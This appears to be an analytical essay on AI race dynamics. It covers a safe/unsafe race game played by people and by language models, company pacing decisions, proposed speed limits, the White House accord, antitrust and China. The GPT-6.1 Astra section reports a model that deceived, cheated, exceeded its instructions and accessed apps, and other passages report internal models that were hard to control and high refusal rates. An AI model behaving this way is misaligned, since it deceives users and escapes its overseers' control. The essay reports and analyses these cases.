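Two experiments from the summer of 2026 turned these ideas into a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a race in which people competed in pairs, each playing a technology company. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A safe move took them forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned at least 2 units immediately, while a safe move earned at most 1. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the players split if they were tied.

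The winner might still suffer a setback and lose everything, including what it had earned along the way. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner that had always moved unsafely had a 60 percent chance of a setback.

Under these rules, a player could gain a lot by taking a small risk. If both players moved safely for nine rounds, they tied and each got 59 units. If one of them instead made a single unsafe move, that player would win the whole prize. In the 60 percent group, the chance of a setback would be only 6.7 percent, so that player could expect about 103 units.

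Fernández Domingos and Han announced in advance that they would test whether people moved more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, and whether a person's general attitude to risk predicted unsafe moves. They found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. Someone with a 50 percent chance of moving unsafely after the rival moved safely would have an estimated chance of about 65 to 70 percent after the rival moved unsafely.

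Players who were behind also chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead. In the clearest estimate, a player who would choose the unsafe move half the time when level would choose it 57 percent of the time when one step behind and 43 percent of the time when one step ahead.

The evidence for this second pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the analysis, and even then it applied when both players had just moved safely. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, possibly because unsafe moves put people in front, so the leaders included many habitual risk-takers.

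### The same game with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the two-player game with seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). In the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

Other races had three to five players and used two of OpenAI's smaller models. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk.

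| Share of moves that were unsafe | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-loving executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as people seemed to, but when its executive was fond of risk, it took more risks when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this happened because frequent unsafe moves had put it in the lead, not because leading made it take more risks. Being ahead or behind hardly affected how much risk GPT-5.4-nano took.

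Such models may also understand the game poorly. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. These results are therefore weak evidence of how AI companies behave, though they might matter if companies let AI agents make such decisions for them.

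### What the game leaves out

The game has no shared catastrophe. A setback hurts only the player who caused it, and only if that player wins the race, so a player who expects to lose can move unsafely at no risk. This alone could make people more reckless when they are behind. But a real laggard would suffer from a catastrophe that its own system caused.

The players also can't share research, because a safe move produces nothing that a rival could use. The game therefore mainly tests safety practice, and can't show whether people free-ride on safety knowledge or on someone else's delay. Testing that would require a game in which a safe move protects both players and a setback hurts both.

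### What OpenAI lost by shelving a model

Companies' decisions in 2026 are messier evidence, but they had real stakes. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release a stronger version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception in the model, which also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

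OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer for an improvement, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. OpenAI lost whatever the shelved model would have earned in that time. It may not have delayed the successor, since a company can keep training its next model while holding back the current one.

There is no clear sign that rivals used the gap to catch up. By Parekh's comparison, OpenAI was still level with Anthropic in late November. Google moved closer to the front in October with Gemini 4 Argon, but it must have done most of the work on that model before OpenAI's decision.

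OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model's main improvement was to be in handling tasks without human help. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product for such work. OpenAI also still had a leading model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old. The decision shows that a company with a close rival will give up some sales to avoid releasing a faulty model, but it is weaker evidence that the company would give up its competitive position.

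### Models that stay inside the company

In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

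Keeping a model internal costs a company sales and gives rivals more time to sell competing products. But it doesn't necessarily slow the company's research, and could lengthen its lead if the model helps build the next one. Mills gives no figures for how much the companies lost or their rivals gained.

Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

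Delaying training sets a developer back more than delaying a release, because it also delays later models. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is therefore the hardest case for the free-riding argument to explain. The delay is too recent to show whether rivals will gain from it.

Both companies slowed down somewhat while they were roughly level with each other, which a strict version of the argument would not predict. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model offers one possible explanation. If the race is not very decisive, a few weeks' delay barely changes the odds of winning, so even close rivals have room to be careful. The companies have not yet shown what they would do if a delay threatened to put them permanently behind, and in February Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause.

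Laggards also vary in how careful they are. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with weak safeguards against hacking, but deliberately limited the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro while it was still behind the frontier.

### Whether calls to slow down protect the leaders

In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both called for a slower pace (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Their companies were at or near the front at the time. Critics have long suspected that leaders who talk about danger want to keep competitors out. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were stirring up fears of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control.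 Hassabis rejected the charge. Meta was behind and released its models openly, so it had its own interest in avoiding such rules.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption addresses the accusation only as it concerns start-ups, because it doesn't cover large rivals.

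Self-interest and real danger can both lead a company to support the same rule. In the earlier worked example, the leader could expect 56 and the laggard 24 if both went at full speed. Suppose both wait three months instead, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 20 to 12 percent. The leader's chance of winning stays at 70 percent, so it can expect 61.6 and the laggard 26.4. Both gain, though the leader gains more. The laggard would still prefer the leader to wait alone, which would give the laggard 35.2.

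If there is no danger, waiting together changes neither side's chance of winning, but the leader sells the best product for three more months while customers wait for a better one. People who think the risk is small therefore have the most reason to be suspicious of a leader that favors waiting. How suspicious they should be also depends on what the rule limits, because a rule that stops everyone where they are preserves the lead, while one that limits only the most capable models means laggards can catch up.

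Laggards can also have selfish reasons to call for a slowdown. An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, a pause that would mainly have held back OpenAI. Elon Musk signed it and founded a competitor, xAI, the same year.

The voluntary delays are some evidence that the leaders mean what they say, since a company that only wanted to restrain its rivals would have no reason to restrain itself first. But a short delay may let a company look sincere while giving up little, and Anthropic's share price rose after its announcement.

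The employees who spoke to Axios are harder to dismiss as lobbyists, because some of them feared that their own executives would put profits before safety, and a ban on releasing the strongest models could reduce the value of any shares they hold. But stories about models too powerful to release can also attract investors and customers, as Altman implied when he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". A leading developer could answer the suspicion of self-interest more convincingly by backing a limit that let its rivals catch up.

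## Rules and agreements that would change the incentive

The three explanations for weak safety efforts point to different remedies. If leaders hold back because rivals use their research for free, someone else could fund it. If leaders race for the rewards of being first, a rule has to slow every developer at once. If careful leaders already do better than their rivals, they may need little more than a reliable way to check on one another. Companies and governments proposed versions of all three remedies in 2026 and tried a few.

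### Making delay cheaper

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that automated AI research will outrun people's ability to control it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down, because at present nobody could slow the whole frontier even if everyone wanted to.

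Their reasoning fits the account based on the prize, since they discuss competition and don't mention rivals' use of safety research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

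1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

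Anthropic committed only to the first step. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation and listed what the company was already doing voluntarily. The proposed legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
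| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block releases and training | Agreed to an outside assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | Evaluators have started work |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to improve later ones | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
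| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse |

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. During its 14 days, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work, so the wait favours safety research over capability research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and rivals. The prize account predicts such pressure, because a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would make its competitors wait too.

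### How much time the waiting periods buy

A waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, a company that waits 60 days still does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses ten days. These losses add up over successive models, and are larger when each model is a bigger improvement.

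*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimated the total effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The middle two columns show Lifland's figures, and the last column shows Gould and Bostock's.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
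|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland describes his as highly uncertain. Still, they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones. At 14 days each, the waits would total twelve weeks.

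Anthropic's six-week training delay may matter even less. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They could both be right, since customers may get the next model six weeks late, which costs Anthropic sales, while its research loses only a few days. If so, the company risked less of its lead than six weeks suggests, and its decision is easier to reconcile with the free-riding argument.

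### Limits on computing power or on capability

In September, Amodei considered two ways of pacing the frontier. A government could cap the computing power that companies use for capability research, or it could block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching safety. He now prefers the second because, according to Parekh, it rewards companies for making their models safer and doesn't merely slow them down. Parekh notes that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the only prominent industry leader to oppose pacing in September.

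Capability thresholds would give safety research a commercial return, since the first company to show that its model was safe could go ahead while its rivals waited. This could reduce free-riding, but only if the company kept its method secret, because rivals could use a published method to pass the same test and the company would lose its reward. A regulator could require publication after a fixed period, as patents do, although until then rivals' models would be less safe than they could be.

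Lifland prefers caps on computing power. He argues that nobody can yet reliably measure a new model's risk, so decisions about whether it is safe enough will be disputed. A cap is easier to check, but it gives a company no extra reason to do safety research.

OpenAI proposed a third approach on the day Amodei's November essay appeared. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. But Parekh points out that they proposed no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

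The formal models differ on how much of this is necessary. In Gan's model, evaluators alone would change little, because laboratories race even when they know exactly what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about evaluators, who could expose cheating quickly. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found. An evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to its waiting period without revealing the company's methods, which would avoid the kind of redaction that Anthropic imposed on METR.

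The free-riding argument also implies that a limit on all companies would make a leader more willing to delay, because it keeps its lead when everyone waits. But by the same argument, companies would still do too little safety research in the extra time.

### Requiring the same precautions from everyone

On September 29, 2026, six chief executives and other leaders of technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

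1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

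The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal requirements, penalties or limit on the speed of development, and Gan concluded that it would not slow the race.

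The accord mainly concerns safety practice, which requires money and staff but does not necessarily delay training, since auditors can work while it continues. It also covers companies behind the leaders, such as Meta and xAI, which is valuable when the hazard is shared because the least careful developer can undo the others' precautions. The accord's outside audits also go further than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did in its early years. But AI auditors will report to each company's own board, while the nuclear operators' inspectors share their grades with chief executives across the industry.

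Sharing the audits could make them much more useful. Anthropic's conditional promise to match its competitors' protections, for example, requires strong evidence about rivals, who currently have little reason to provide it. The accord is therefore most likely to work if the optimistic account is right that leaders would be more careful if they could trust their competitors. If the main problem is the prize, six well-audited companies could still go as fast as before.

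A separate arrangement lets the US government review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had agreed to a voluntary framework, but that the administration would not publish it or disclose which models it covers. Smaller laboratories were unhappy. A laggard can't prepare to follow the rules if it can't find out whether they will apply to it. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the leaders are following them.

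State laws are public and carry penalties. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), a first violation in New York can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter. Damage to a company's reputation may deter it more than the fine.

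Amodei wants Congress to set a minimum standard that states are free to exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. If federal law stopped states from going further, nobody could correct a weak federal standard. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Parekh notes that a bill would still need Trump's signature.

### Paying for safety research

The usual remedy for an undersupplied public good is for the government to pay for it. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in July 2025 when it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research, backed by several governments, companies and charities. Publicly funded researchers don't have to worry that a competitor will use their results, and can publish them immediately. However, the sums are tiny by the industry's standards. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends £15 million on computing in less than five hours.

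Funding alone may also not be enough for some of the most useful research. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, but only their developers can fully examine them. A public programme might therefore need to secure access to unreleased models as well as fund research on them.

If the free-riding argument is right, public funding should work well, because it gets the research done even if no company wants to pay. The benefit would be smaller under the prize account, because companies would still race. Gan's laboratories offset about a third of any improvement in safety research by going faster. Fudenberg and Koh's model again gives more reason for hope, because faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to sustain.

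Governments could instead subsidise companies' own safety research, for example through tax credits. The credits that Bloom and colleagues studied applied to research in general, and a similar credit for AI would make capability research cheaper too. A credit limited to safety would require officials to decide which work qualifies, and companies would have an incentive to relabel other work as safety research. Human feedback would be hard to classify because it improved both safety and the product.

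Another possibility is to change the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that each divide their spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps them compete. When the developers are alike, a tax on computing power would reduce the danger if performance improves faster than safety as spending grows, but would increase it if safety improves faster.

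Subsidising just one developer can also reduce the risk of disaster. In the model, a large enough subsidy can bring the risk as low as the government likes, presumably because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to cut corners. The subsidy usually lowers the risk if that developer is much more worried about disaster than its rivals, but often raises it if the developer is only somewhat more worried. A government would have to know which developer was much more worried than the others, and by subsidising it would be choosing the winner of the race.

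A government could also pay the leading company to delay. In the earlier worked example, a payment of 4 would have more than covered the leader's loss of 3.2. A government could afford this if a short delay costs the company only some sales. But if a lead compounds, the company would want compensation for everything it might have earned by winning, which could be more than any government would pay.

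### Doing safety research together

Companies can also share the cost among themselves. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders and several charities set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In Ding's model, a confidential channel like this one worked better than public warnings.

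In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models in most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Reports of joint safety work by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic followed in September 2026.

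Joint research resembles the exchange of know-how among von Hippel's steelmakers, and it weakens the free-riding argument's fourth premise, that rivals don't repay the leader. It works best among companies with similar abilities, since a distant laggard has less to offer, and best of all for findings with little commercial value. The prize account is compatible with joint research but implies that it won't slow anyone down.

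### How antitrust law gets in the way

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. If two companies agree to delay releasing better products, a court could treat this like a cartel's agreement to produce less. Both the government and customers can sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses.

Four consumers sued in September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says this could have harmed paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI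 would not wait for one.

Companies can lawfully copy each other's decisions if they haven't agreed to do so. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators could be an ordinary competitive response, but the plaintiffs could present it as acceptance of an offer. The uncertainty alone may discourage companies from publicly responding to one another's commitments, which would weaken Amodei's race to the top.

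Safety is a poor defence for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the court held that antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The case for pacing AI rests on a claim very similar to the engineers'.

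Courts and officials have some reason to be suspicious of sharing agreements. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls for free. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had also agreed to hold back the equipment, and they settled without admitting it. If every company gets every improvement for free, none can gain an advantage by inventing one, so an agreement meant to fix underinvestment can cause it.

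AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse, though they think companies could hold properly structured safety talks. An American exemption wouldn't cover other jurisdictions, and Europe has no authority that the companies could ask for a waiver, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

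AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have several ways to cooperate, which leave more room than the debate suggests. For example, American companies can register a joint research venture with the government, which limits what they owe a successful plaintiff to the plaintiff's actual losses. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, although its answer doesn't stop customers from suing.

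Under antitrust law, joint research, shared tests and confidential warnings are easier to defend than an agreement about speed. Antitrust law is therefore the greatest obstacle to such an agreement, which is the most important measure under the prize account. Legislation would largely avoid the problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree on a speed limit if the law set one.

### Developers outside the agreement

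None of the American measures binds a developer in China. The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, along with the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. The hotline could spread urgent warnings of the kind that Soviet secrecy about the first spacewalk prevented, but it doesn't require either country to adopt safety measures or slow down.

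A rule that leaves out a capable laggard can be worse for the leader than no rule. As an invented example, suppose three developers are competing for a prize worth 100. An American leader has a 55 percent chance of winning, an American rival has a 30 percent chance, and a foreign developer has a 15 percent chance. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if nobody waits.

| Who waits three months | Risk of catastrophe | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff |
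|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 55% | 44.0 |
| Only the leader | 16% | 45% | 37.8 |
| Both American developers | 14% | 49% | 42.1 |
| All three | 12% | 55% | 48.4 |

The American rule hurts the leader less than waiting alone, because its closest rival waits too. But the foreign developer uses the time to catch up, and its systems are no safer. The leader would support the rule only if it kept at least a 51.2 percent chance of winning, which means losing less than four percentage points to the foreign developer. It would accept the rule if that developer were too weak to benefit much from the three months, but would lobby against it if the developer were strong.

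U.S. companies just below the frontier pose a milder version of this problem. Amodei's law wouldn't apply to them at first, so they could catch up while the leaders waited, but they would have to wait too once they got close.

Parekh reports that Amodei puts American companies no more than six to twelve months ahead of China in most cases. The waiting periods that Lifland and Gould and Bostock modelled would use up only part of such a lead. Amodei wants to extend the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and supports three bills before Congress for this purpose. Such export controls make an American slowdown less risky by keeping China further behind. But they may also make China less willing to accept a common rule, since it could see them as an attempt to win the race.

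Lifland thinks making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement between the two is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether the laggard would slow down after the leader had let it catch up.
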